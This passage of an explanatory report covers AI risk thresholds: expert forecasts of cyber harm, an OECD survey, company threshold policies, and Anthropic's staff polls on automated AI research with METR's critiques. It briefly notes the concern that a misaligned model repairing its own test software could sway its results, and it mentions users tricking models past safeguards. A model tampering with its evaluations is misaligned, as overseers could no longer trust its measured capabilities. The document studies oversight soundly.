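The reader also objected that if experts agree about the steps but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps combine, and SaferAI's method leaves that decision to the organisers. The final figure may therefore look more certain than it is. SaferAI conceded that it didn't know whether the gain from asking narrow questions remains after the estimates are multiplied. It would like to use both methods and compare the results, but it hasn't yet had the time or the money to pay enough experts.

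### When a model solves every puzzle

SaferAI's method requires a benchmark on which the best models still score well below the maximum. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved a little over half of it in late 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved all 35 of the puzzles that could be run, on all ten attempts at each. The company no longer considers the benchmark informative enough about leading models. SaferAI's experts had used Cybench as their scale, and a model reached the top of it about a year after the pilot and four months after the full method came out.

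Taken literally, the pilot's results now imply that criminals with full use of such a model have a 40% to 65% chance of succeeding at the malicious-software step. Access greatly affects this estimate, and Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected users. If a criminal group had a one-in-ten chance of getting the model and otherwise worked without AI, its overall chance of success at this step would be 0.1 × 58% + 0.9 × 25%, or about 28%.

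Even with full access, the experts' estimate may not apply. They assumed that the AI could solve the puzzle in front of them and nothing harder. A model that solves every puzzle has no known limit, so it doesn't meet that condition. Their figure is at best a lower bound on the estimate they would give for such a model.

The curve will also give the same estimate for every later model, however capable, because all these models are at the same level c on the Cybench scale, and a forecaster who uses only that scale has to give them the same F(c). Yet models with the same Cybench score can differ on other benchmarks. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview and an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, both scored 100% on Cybench, but on CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 known flaws in real software, Mythos Preview scored 83% and Opus 4.6 scored 67%.

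A similar problem came up in a public argument about Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts how sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 did equally well on a range of hacking benchmarks. Equal scores are good evidence of equal ability in the middle of a benchmark's scale, but near the top they may only mean that the benchmark has too few hard questions to tell the models apart.

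Newer tests can address the dispute between groups A and B more directly than puzzles could. Outside testers had Mythos Preview attack a simulated company network, a task with many connected steps that they thought would take an expert more than ten hours. The model completed it, which counts against group B's view that AI can handle only isolated problems. But the network had no active defenders, and the model failed in another simulation, of industrial equipment. Group B could reasonably answer that a well-defended company is still a much harder target.

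### How long a new benchmark lasts

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete by themselves. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* In November 2025, it had estimated 8 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the newest models are also starting to exceed the limits of AISI's tests.

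If researchers build a benchmark whose hardest task is eight times as long as anything current models can manage, models would need three doublings to exhaust it, which would take two years at the slower rate and 14 months at the faster one. Human experts working through SaferAI's nine scenarios one at a time would need more than 14 months, so models could exhaust the benchmark before the experts finished.

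Several organisations are building replacements. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that Irregular, a company that tests AI models for developers and governments, released a new benchmark of offensive tasks in late June. A risk curve drawn for one benchmark doesn't apply to another, but researchers could link the two by running older models on both. If a model whose limit on Cybench is the 123-minute puzzle scores 20% on the new benchmark, then the experts' 35% estimate for that puzzle applies to a score of 20%. This works only up to Cybench's hardest puzzle. Current models are already past that point, so experts have to make new estimates for them.

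The reader who objected to splitting up the question also doubted that benchmark scores reveal much about what Mythos Preview could do in the world. SaferAI agreed that relying on two benchmarks was probably its main limitation and is adding other evidence, including simulated networks, records of how models behave during tests, and reports of real incidents.

The baseline also needs updating, because the 25% chance without AI applies to a particular period. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body, says clear thresholds for extreme risks from hacking are inherently difficult to set because new flaws keep appearing and people keep repairing old ones. If companies use AI to repair their software, the same criminals with the same model may succeed less often next year.

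Unlike forecasts of extinction, these estimates could be checked against real losses, although SaferAI hasn't done this yet. One of its models predicts that each criminal group will carry out substantially more extortion attacks once AI can solve all of BountyBench, an increase that security firms should be able to see in their data. But it would be hard to say how much of the increase was due to AI reaching that level, because AI models, attackers and defences would all have changed in the meantime.

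## Policy experts and companies try to agree on thresholds

SaferAI's method estimates the damage from an AI model, but somebody still has to decide how much damage is tolerable. Schuett and colleagues asked policy experts who should decide this and how. They ran the survey with the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, from mid-September to mid-October 2024, and published the results in August 2025.

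They invited 268 members of the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 other AI researchers. Of these 379 people, 166 took part. They rated 98 statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" (−2) to "strongly agree" (+2). Every question was optional, and only 116 people finished the survey.

### Several thresholds, set by several parties

Participants agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify whether a model has passed a threshold (a mean score of 1.56). They wanted different kinds of threshold for different purposes (1.13), and they wanted panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people to set the thresholds (1.08). They firmly rejected letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and mildly rejected letting governments do so alone (−0.42). They worried a great deal about conflicts of interest (1.54) and thought companies might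 play down risks to stay below a threshold (1.44).

They were readier to require more safeguards than to stop development.

| Statement | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds should determine when a model needs more safeguards | 1.21 |
| Capability thresholds should determine whether development pauses | 0.50 |
| Companies should pause if a model passes a capability threshold and they can't provide adequate safeguards | 0.83 |
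| Red lines should determine whether development pauses | 0.93 |
| Companies should pause if a model crosses a red line | 1.27 |

Most people may have supported pausing, even though the statement scored 0.50. On that statement, 21.7% neither agreed nor disagreed, and the standard deviation was 0.958, the second highest in the survey. If the standard deviation describes the spread of individual answers, roughly 60% must have agreed, and between 10% and 20% disagreed. The score was higher when the statement specified that the company had no adequate safeguards, so some people who didn't agree may have objected to pausing only when safeguards were available.

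People from the private sector were neutral about deriving a capability threshold from a risk threshold (−0.08), while the others tended to favour this (0.70). They were also less worried that poor tests make capability thresholds hard to set (0.67, compared with 1.46). But only about a fifth of those who gave their sector worked in the private sector, so these comparisons involve few people.

### Compute, reasons and tiers

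Participants disagreed most over the statement that some thresholds should depend on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The EU AI Act sets one such threshold at 10^25 operations. Compute is easy to measure, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. But as Raman and colleagues point out, better data and methods can make a model more capable without extra compute. If methods became three times as efficient every year, a developer could match a model at the EU's threshold two years later with a ninth of the compute. Participants widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable (1.20), and they gave some support to using it to pick out models for closer scrutiny (0.68).

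They also had no favourite way to justify a risk threshold. Expert opinion (0.63), the limits that other dangerous industries use (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59) scored almost the same, although these methods could give very different answers. OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of a later panel discussion, gives an example from aviation. The US regulator tolerates a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing. If a developer applied that limit to each hour an AI system runs, a single copy running all year would have about a 1-in-114,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. A million copies at that limit would be expected to cause almost nine catastrophes a year. A limit borrowed from another industry is therefore of little use until somebody decides what it applies to, such as each copy or all copies together.

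The answers about the number of tiers are harder to interpret. Participants wanted one level above which risk is unacceptable (1.25) and another below which it is broadly acceptable (0.91). But they were neutral about having two tiers of risk threshold, one for each purpose (0.02). They also wanted separate risk thresholds for different harms, such as deaths and economic damage (1.22), so they may have thought two tiers were too few. Some may have been unsure, since 9.3% answered "I don't know" to the statement about two tiers.

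### The questions nobody asked

None of the survey's 98 statements were about where a threshold should lie, so someone who thinks AI passed the danger threshold last year could give the same answers as someone who expects it to stay safe for 50 years. Nearly a third of the responses were neutral even on whether thresholds should be numerical.

The survey also had no question about whether thresholds are a suitable tool. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that this may have implied that thresholds are desirable, and that the questions about compute and capability may have suggested that thresholds should focus on the model. Some participants complained that the questions seemed to be based on the assumption that more capable AI is always riskier. Four found the fixed answers too restrictive for people who rejected the survey's assumptions.

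Some of the agreement may also be weaker than it looks. Participants strongly agreed that thresholds should be "future-proof" (1.47), which the survey defined as updating them periodically. Schuett and colleagues warn that people could also take the word to mean that a threshold should withstand changes in technology. Participants who wanted permanent thresholds might therefore have endorsed the same statement as those who wanted regular updates.

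Experts raised the missing question when they discussed the first results in November 2024. According to the OECD's summary (2025), they suggested that a threshold might be appropriate where risk rises substantially above some value, and gave speed limits as an example. That seems to require a sharp rise in risk around that value. But the danger of driving rises fairly smoothly with speed, and speed limits are still useful because police can measure speed and drivers know the rule in advance. For the same reasons, a threshold for AI could be useful even if risk rises smoothly, provided outsiders can measure what the threshold refers to.

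### Three companies and their cyber thresholds

Companies have had to write thresholds before experts agreed on them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) compares the wording of Anthropic's, Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's thresholds. The table shows the cyber thresholds from that comparison.

| Company and date of policy | What a model must do to pass |
|---|---|
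| Anthropic, February 2026 | No cyber threshold |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Give enough help with major attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| OpenAI "High", April 2025 | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" |
| OpenAI "Critical", April 2025 | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction |

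Anthropic's May 2025 policy mentioned destructive cyberattacks but said that the exact threshold and safeguards were not yet clear. The company dropped the category in February 2026 without settling either. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four capability thresholds, none of them for hacking. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, still treats cyberattacks as a risk that needs a critical threshold. It also adds lower "tracked" levels for some other dangers, including chemical and biological weapons, but not for hacking. Anterola and colleagues used the previous version, so part of their comparison was out of date when they published it.

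OpenAI defines its thresholds by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind defines its own by how much harm would follow. A model that could take over a reasonably well-protected company network by itself, but that only 50 vetted security researchers could use, would cross OpenAI's "High" threshold. It might not cross Google DeepMind's, because few criminals could get access to it. Anthropic has no threshold for this capability.

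Two models released in April 2026 provide a real example. Testers gave each of them ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company network that takes 32 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack twice, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it six times. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as "High" and added the safeguards that its policy requires. Anterola and colleagues judge that Mythos Preview also met OpenAI's definition, but it triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy. (With only ten attempts each, two equally capable models would differ by this much about one time in six, so the test is weak evidence that Mythos Preview was the better hacker.)

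This doesn't show that Anthropic was less careful, since it initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected users. But it chose to do so, and outsiders could not have used its policy to predict the restriction or to check whether the company had kept a promise.

Passing a threshold also has different consequences at different companies. According to GovAI, Anthropic's first policy committed it to pausing if it couldn't provide adequate safeguards in time. This commitment is close to the statement that scored 0.83 in the survey. Anthropic now says it can't follow its recommendations for the whole industry alone, because if a careful company stops, the least careful ones could set the pace. Google DeepMind considers what other public models can do when it decides whether a release is acceptable. It regards the extra risk from its own release as probably low if a rival has already released a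 similar model with few safeguards. By this reasoning, two companies could each use the other's model to justify releasing their own.

### Converting thresholds into expected harm

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum that outsiders could check, though companies could still adopt something stricter. For hacking, they convert the companies' wording into expected harm by multiplying the number of attempts by the chance of success and the damage per success, much as SaferAI does. They then adjust the total for who can use the model.

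For example, they assume that criminals without AI make 80 million phishing attempts a year, trying to trick people into giving away their passwords. They assume that 10% of these succeed and that each success causes $10,000 in damage, for a total of $80 billion. A publicly available model as capable as Mythos Preview would add 16 million attempts, of which 12% would succeed, causing another $19.2 billion in damage. Nine other kinds of attack bring the total added damage to $67.9 billion a year.

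| Who can use the model | Exposure compared with public access | Added damage per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, on their own computers | 200% | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through the company's service | 100% | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, through a service with safety filters | 45% to 60% | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users | 0.1% to 9% | $0.32 billion |
| Company staff | Almost 0% | Less than $0.01 billion |

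They compare these totals with $1 billion, a figure from California's SB 53, although that figure is for a single incident and the totals add up millions of separate crimes over a year. To get below $1 billion, a company would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. This kind of requirement has an advantage over a threshold on capability alone, because an auditor could ask how often banned users get through the vetting or trick the model into helping them.

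The proposed cyber threshold isn't based on the damage figures. Anterola and colleagues would require stronger safeguards once a model sometimes completes the 32-step attack using at most 100 million tokens (small pieces of text). Yet by their calculation, a public model that never completes it would add $49.9 billion in damage a year, mostly through phishing, fraud and other crimes that need little skill. Anyone who used $1 billion as a risk threshold would have to restrict much weaker models. Anterola and colleagues reply that their threshold doesn't depend on the dollar figures, and that going from no completed attacks to some is a meaningful change in itself.

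They also don't want the threshold to depend on one lucky attempt, so they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the type of interval they chose, one success is enough no matter how many attempts the model makes. A model with a 5% chance of completing the attack on each attempt would have a 40% chance of passing the threshold in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50. They would fix the number of attempts in advance but don't say what it should be.

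### Estimates waiting for experts

Anterola and colleagues admit that they chose most of the inputs themselves. The total for cybercrime without AI comes from outside research, which estimates about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They chose figures for the ten kinds of attack that add up to this total. The exposure percentages are also their own estimates, with no source. If the true percentages for vetted users are a little over three times as high as estimated, the harm from vetted access would also exceed $1 billion.

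One of their estimates conflicts with another. For serious attacks on large companies, they assume a 60% chance of success because Mythos Preview completed six of ten attempts. But multiplying their estimates for the separate steps of such an attack gives 8.4%. Using 8.4% would lower the estimated added damage from these attacks from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion. They point out the conflict but don't resolve it. They also leave out any benefit from defenders using AI. This omission matters most for phishing and fraud, where they think defensive AI is most mature.

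They want panels of experts to replace these estimates, using the IDEA protocol from SaferAI's pilot study, and auditors to measure how well safeguards work. Until then, they firmly endorse only one result, that public access to such a model would cause more than $1 billion in harm a year. This result holds across the whole range for the cybercrime total but still depends on their assumption about how many attacks AI adds.

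For biological weapons, they give no number, even though the companies' wording is more alike. All three companies have a threshold for AI that helps people with limited skills or resources cause very serious harm. But there are almost no sophisticated modern attacks to learn from, so nobody can observe how often people try, how often they succeed or how many people they kill. Existing tests also mostly cover the early stages of an attack, such as planning.

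The trials that come closest to covering the whole process are also hard to interpret. Before its trials with experts, Anthropic set a twofold improvement as the signal to look for. Claude Opus 4 reached 1.82 times and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 1.97. The company then judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Claude Opus 4.5. The samples were small and Anthropic reported no confidence intervals, so the gap between 1.97 and 2 may be due to chance.

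Similarly worded thresholds also change over time. In April 2026, Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapon covered AI that could "significantly help" teams with expert support. The company conceded that many models already met this threshold if it was read literally. By July, it had changed the threshold to AI that can replace scarce experts, of whom there might be only hundreds in the world. A forecast about the April version would therefore no longer apply.

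Biosecurity experts have already estimated the overall risk of an epidemic, but Anterola and colleagues want a panel to estimate how much AI raises the chance of success at each stage of an attack. The panel would use a method that several companies accept. Anterola and colleagues would then set the threshold by how much AI helps at the stages that are now hardest to complete. They warn that the estimates would still be only structured expert opinion, because nobody can check them against attacks that have never happened.

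## Anthropic asks its staff whether a model has reached the threshold

Biosecurity experts have almost no modern attacks to learn from, but AI researchers can at least judge whether an AI system could do their own job. In early 2026, Anthropic asked some of its researchers to make this judgment about Claude Opus 4.6. Their answers became Anthropic's main evidence that the model had not reached the company's capability threshold for automating AI research.

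Anthropic's February 2026 *System Card* for the model sets the threshold at AI that could take over everything an "entry-level, remote-only Researcher" does at the company. Anthropic considered this a very high bar. A model that could do most of a junior researcher's short tasks would not meet it, because the job also requires reliable work on long projects.

Anthropic worried that AI able to do such research by itself might speed up AI progress so much that the company could no longer assess and reduce the risks in time. This ability would also be an early sign that AI could do dangerous research in other fields. If a model reached the threshold, Anthropic had promised to identify the main risks from a model with misaligned goals and explain how it had made them acceptable. Anthropic set this threshold even though it thought the risk rises gradually, with no "bright line" at which it becomes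 concerning.

### Tests the model had outgrown

Anthropic had built automated tests to rule out that a model had reached the threshold. A model that fails at a junior researcher's typical tasks presumably can't do the whole job.

| Test | Level Anthropic had set | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Making a piece of code run faster | 100 times as fast | 190 times, or 427 times with experimental tools |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4 times as fast | 34 times |
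| Training a simulated four-legged robot | Score of 12 | 21 to 22 |
| Research tasks based on Anthropic's own work | Score of 0.6 | 0.61 |
| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language (complex cases) | 90% | 66% |

The model passed most of the tests, so the tests could no longer rule out that it had reached the threshold. Passing them didn't show that it had, either, because the hardest tests correspond to only about 40 hours of an expert's work. Models had already stopped scoring low on biology tests, so companies could no longer cite low scores there as evidence of safety.

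Anthropic had also used Opus 4.6 to fix the software that ran its tests, often under time pressure. It acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to influence its own results, though it did not consider this a significant risk with Opus 4.6. Polling staff avoids that problem, and Anthropic thought that measuring AI's effect on real research might be more accurate than another fixed set of tasks.

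### Eleven, three and two

Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher in their area within three months, given better "scaffolding" (the software that supplies a model with tools, memory and instructions). A "yes" meant a probability above 50%. The staff therefore had to forecast improvements that nobody had made yet, as well as judge the model.

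Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already replace such a researcher. Some of the last five had given other answers that conflicted with this, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help, or thinking that it had barely sped up their own work. Anthropic contacted all five. It reported that they either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and it concluded that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

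Sixteen people is a small sample. If they were typical of the technical staff, the first answers are compatible with 14% to 56% of the staff thinking that the threshold was met or soon would be. Even the final count of zero is compatible with about 17% of them thinking so.

The participants may not have been typical, and it isn't obvious who should take part. In earlier polls, Anthropic had focused on the heaviest users of its models. This time it included people from general research and maintenance roles, because heavy users' work may be unusually easy to automate. But people who seldom use a model know less about what it can do. On average, the participants thought that Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity by 152%, with answers from 30% to 700%. Heavy users had given higher figures in the past.

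Anthropic had not decided in advance how many "yes" answers would count as passing. It expected a model at the threshold to get many, from most or all parts of the company, so five out of 16 might not have been enough. The final decision belonged to the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy. Besides these answers, they had written comments in which staff complained that the model lacked "taste" and struggled to revise its plans. They also had examples of real tasks at which the model had failed but a junior researcher would have succeeded.

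The company admitted that its case for Opus 4.6 being below the threshold was weaker than for any earlier model, and that the next models would probably cross it. It therefore prepared the written argument about misalignment that a "yes" would have required, and it already had the other requirement, a level of security, in place. So the poll made little difference to Opus 4.6's safeguards, but it was a poor precedent for a decision with more at stake.

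### What "unlikely" can hide

In spring 2026, METR reviewed a February report in which Anthropic used the poll to argue that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the poll provided little evidence about the level of risk.

Its most serious criticism of the form was that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, the results would have looked the same as if they had all put it at 1%. If a company ruled out the threshold for three successive models based on such answers, and each model had an independent 40% chance of reaching it, there would be a 78% chance that the company was wrong at least once.

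A cautious developer might want to stop once there is a 1% chance that its model has passed a danger threshold, so a poll that can't distinguish a 1% chance from a 49% chance is no use to that developer.

METR also thought the wording might lead people to understate the model's abilities. The survey's title referred to ASL-4, the stricter safety level linked to the threshold, and its first line described the survey as one of the main inputs on ruling that level "out or in". The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so an employee who did expect them had to disagree with the heading before answering. METR considered this a minor issue and did not object to telling staff what the survey was for.

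The follow-up raised a different problem, because Anthropic had contacted only the people whose answers implied a higher risk. In a hypothetical poll of 100 staff, 30 believe that a model has reached the threshold, and one person in five on each side misreads the question and gives the opposite answer.

| Whom the company contacts afterwards | Reported "yes" answers | True number |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 38 | 30 |
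| Only those who said "yes" | 24 | 30 |
| Everybody | 30 | 30 |

If the company follows up only with people who said "yes", it corrects the 14 mistaken "yes" answers but misses the six mistaken "no" answers. In this example the result is still slightly closer to the truth than with no follow-up, but the remaining error makes the model look safer. People may also feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a direct conversation than on a form. METR saw only summaries of Anthropic's conversations and found nothing in them to suggest that anyone had pressed the five hard.

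One of the five never gave a new answer. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted them among those who did not think the threshold was met. METR said this wrongly counted a missing response as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not answer the question directly. METR expected Anthropic to correct this in its report and to restore the word "modest". The survey had asked about "modest" improvements to scaffolding, so omitting the word slightly overstated how much the staff had ruled out.

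### A correct "no" to the wrong question

METR also objected that AI could greatly speed up research without completely replacing any researcher, a problem that better wording would not have fixed. For example, AI might do all the programming, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose what to study. If choosing takes a tenth of a researcher's time and AI makes everything else almost instantaneous, she works about ten times as fast. All 16 employees could then truthfully answer that the model can't replace a junior researcher, even though AI progress was accelerating in the way the threshold was meant to detect.

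Anthropic also treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, because it assumed that AI would automate AI research before biology or hacking. METR thought this assumption was probably right but that Anthropic should have argued for it, for instance by comparing AI with human experts in several fields.

METR suggested that Anthropic add an answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or let people write any percentage. People prefer round numbers, so free percentages would be imprecise, but they would at least separate someone at 2% from someone at 45%. METR also suggested that Anthropic ask more people, word the questions neutrally, and report how long each participant had used the model and with what access. It also proposed tracking measures that might reveal an acceleration earlier, such as research spending and how efficiently new methods use computing power.

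METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the fact that people had used it for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. But a company can't have evidence from months of public use when it decides whether to release a model, so the decision in February depended heavily on 16 people's impressions.

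### Developers who misjudged their own speed

METR's doubts about staff polls also came from an earlier randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. After the trial, the developers believed that AI had sped them up, but the measurements showed that it had not.

One participant discussed the result in a LessWrong post, *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*. He thought that anyone who cited it three months later would be making a mistake, and hoped that METR would publish a follow-up. A reader replied that the worst possible time to look for reasons to dismiss a study is when it shows that your own memory has misled you. Both have a point. A measurement of AI tools from early 2025 is weak evidence of how much Opus 4.6 helped anyone a year later, and METR (2026) gave new data on developers' speed in its February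 progress report. But better tools don't necessarily make people better at noticing how much time they save.

In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) asked people how much AI had increased the value of their work. They estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's own staff gave lower answers than any other group, perhaps because they had the earlier findings in mind. A first look at participants' public work also suggested that the highest estimates were exaggerated.

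If people generally overestimate how much AI helps them, they may also overestimate how close it is to replacing them. This would bias a staff poll in the opposite direction from a leading title or a selective follow-up. Nobody can tell from the answers whether these errors roughly cancel out or one dominates. METR was especially doubtful that employees could judge what a model would achieve with the best possible scaffolding if they hadn't spent much time with it.

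### Eighteen staff and a fourfold speed-up

Anthropic next polled 18 staff about Claude Mythos Preview, the model it announced in April. The two extra people barely improve the precision. If 30% of all staff thought a model had reached the threshold, the typical sampling error would be 11.5 percentage points in a poll of 16 and 10.8 in a poll of 18.

A claim that Mythos had made employees about four times as productive attracted more attention. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines* asks exactly what the survey question was and how long people spent on it. The post argues that if Anthropic didn't think the survey meant much, it should admit this or leave such surveys out. Otherwise, it should state its own view using a precisely defined quantity.

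Redwood suggests estimating how much AI accelerates "serial labor". This is roughly how many times faster everyone would have to think and work to get the same results without AI. It is a more demanding measure than "productivity". An engineer who uses AI to produce four times as many charts may feel four times as productive, but if most of the charts weren't worth making, her project will finish only slightly sooner.

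### From a job to a pace

By then, Anthropic had changed the threshold. The new version of its policy referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one, and in April the company had to clarify what this meant. It issued three more versions of the policy between 29 April and 8 July.

Zinner explains that a company can reach the July threshold in two ways. The first is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which is much harder than replacing a junior researcher. The second is to "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at twice the earlier pace. Anthropic compares the pace with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without much help from AI, and with what it would expect now without that help. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must be likely to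 lead to even greater acceleration.

The second route covers the case METR had raised, in which AI transforms research without replacing the researchers. But it applies to the company's progress as a whole, which employees can't assess by thinking about their own jobs.

Their estimates can be converted into an overall pace only with further assumptions. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which AI progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. Finding better methods depends equally on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. If AI makes researchers L times as fast, they then find better methods only √L times as fast. She estimates that methods must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace, which means that they account for between half and two-thirds of progress. With s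 as their share,

overall pace = s × √L + (1 − s)

The table applies this formula to several values of L.

| How many times faster researchers work | Overall pace if s is a half | Overall pace if s is two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 12 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

The median participant in the Opus 4.6 poll reported a twofold productivity gain, which would be far from enough to double the overall pace. Even the fourfold gain claimed for Mythos would fall short. By November, according to Cotra, Anthropic staff were informally reporting a gain of about twelvefold from the company's internal models. That would be enough to double the pace, but if the true gain were only fivefold, the pace would be below the threshold.

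These figures apply to the start of an acceleration. Cotra points out that researchers who work faster use up the easiest ideas sooner, so they need more and more help from AI to keep up the same pace. She guesses that after several months a doubling requires a factor of about 10. She finds it surprising that the staff's figure of 12 is close to hers, but both numbers are very uncertain.

### Just under two

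Anthropic's August *Risk Report* relied on measured trends as well as impressions. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

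METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold by then. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that they hadn't. This has the same weakness as "unlikely" on the staff poll, since it could mean a 10% or a 45% chance that they had.

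Anthropic had not designated any of its current models as exceeding the threshold when it filed its plans to go public that autumn. Those models included Mythos 5, which it had released by mid-June.

METR published a broader study on the same day. Its staff had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on benchmarks, computing power and employees, and had interviewed about 15 people. They used an index that combines benchmark results to estimate how the pace of improvement in Anthropic's models since October 2025 compares with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures.

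| Method | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate for Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from other developers | 1.4 times |

If we treat the interval in the first row as a probability distribution, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. The choice of baseline could also determine whether the figure is above 2. METR compared the new pace with an average over 19 months, while the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained progress without much help from AI. If that progress was 1.2 times as fast as the average, a pace of 1.9 times the average would be only 1.6 times the policy's baseline.

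The threshold also depends on the cause of the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. At twice the old pace, AI would have contributed 0.8 of the extra 1.0, which is surely a "substantial part". The evidence also supports the condition about further acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But he cautions that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work could be slower.

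Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Readers can't fully check METR's conclusion or hers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers advance. METR could still share its main conclusions freely, and much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations anyway.

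### Met by forecast

Zinner traces Anthropic's change of position through three versions of its filing. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it declared the threshold met because of the progress it expected.

Anthropic tentatively judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, still did not meet the threshold and was not close to replacing all its researchers. A question asked in January about whether a released model would reach the threshold by mid-November would therefore resolve as "no", while a question about whether Anthropic would declare the threshold met would resolve as "yes". The two questions sound almost identical, so a carelessly written resolution criterion could easily conflate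 them.

The main argument for forecasting is that measurements arrive late. Suppose AI doubles the pace of progress, the company needs a year of results to be sure of it, and new safeguards take another six months to build. By the time the safeguards are ready, AI will have advanced as far as it would have in three years at the old pace. A company that acts on a good forecast can have the safeguards ready when the acceleration begins.

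Declaring a threshold met with less certainty leads to more false alarms. If a company does so whenever it is 60% sure that a doubling is coming, and its probabilities are accurate, it will be wrong four times in ten. That error rate seems acceptable if the response is better monitoring, but high if the response is to stop research altogether. Anthropic's plans at this threshold are mostly for monitoring. They include keeping records of all critical AI development, using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by both employees and AI systems, and testing its models' goals more thoroughly. After the declaration, the company was still working out what else it should do.

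Anthropic's policy gives no probability for "expect", and the word has at least two meanings. Suppose the company thinks there is a 60% chance that the pace will be 1.8 times the old one and a 40% chance that it will be 2.6 times. The average is 2.12, so the company expects more than a doubling in the statistical sense but not in the everyday sense, because the pace will probably stay below 2. If "expect" means "more likely than not", the company in effect treats acting too late and acting too early as equally bad, since that is the only case in which the stopping rule gives a threshold of 50%.

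A threshold based on expectations also depends on whose expectations they are. Two companies with the same model should reach the same verdict from a test score, but if they rely on forecasts, the company more optimistic about its own research would be first to declare that it had reached the threshold, even if its models were no more capable. Incentives could distort the timing in either direction. Policy experts worry that companies will play down risks to stay below a threshold, but a company about to sell shares has a reason to warn investors early.

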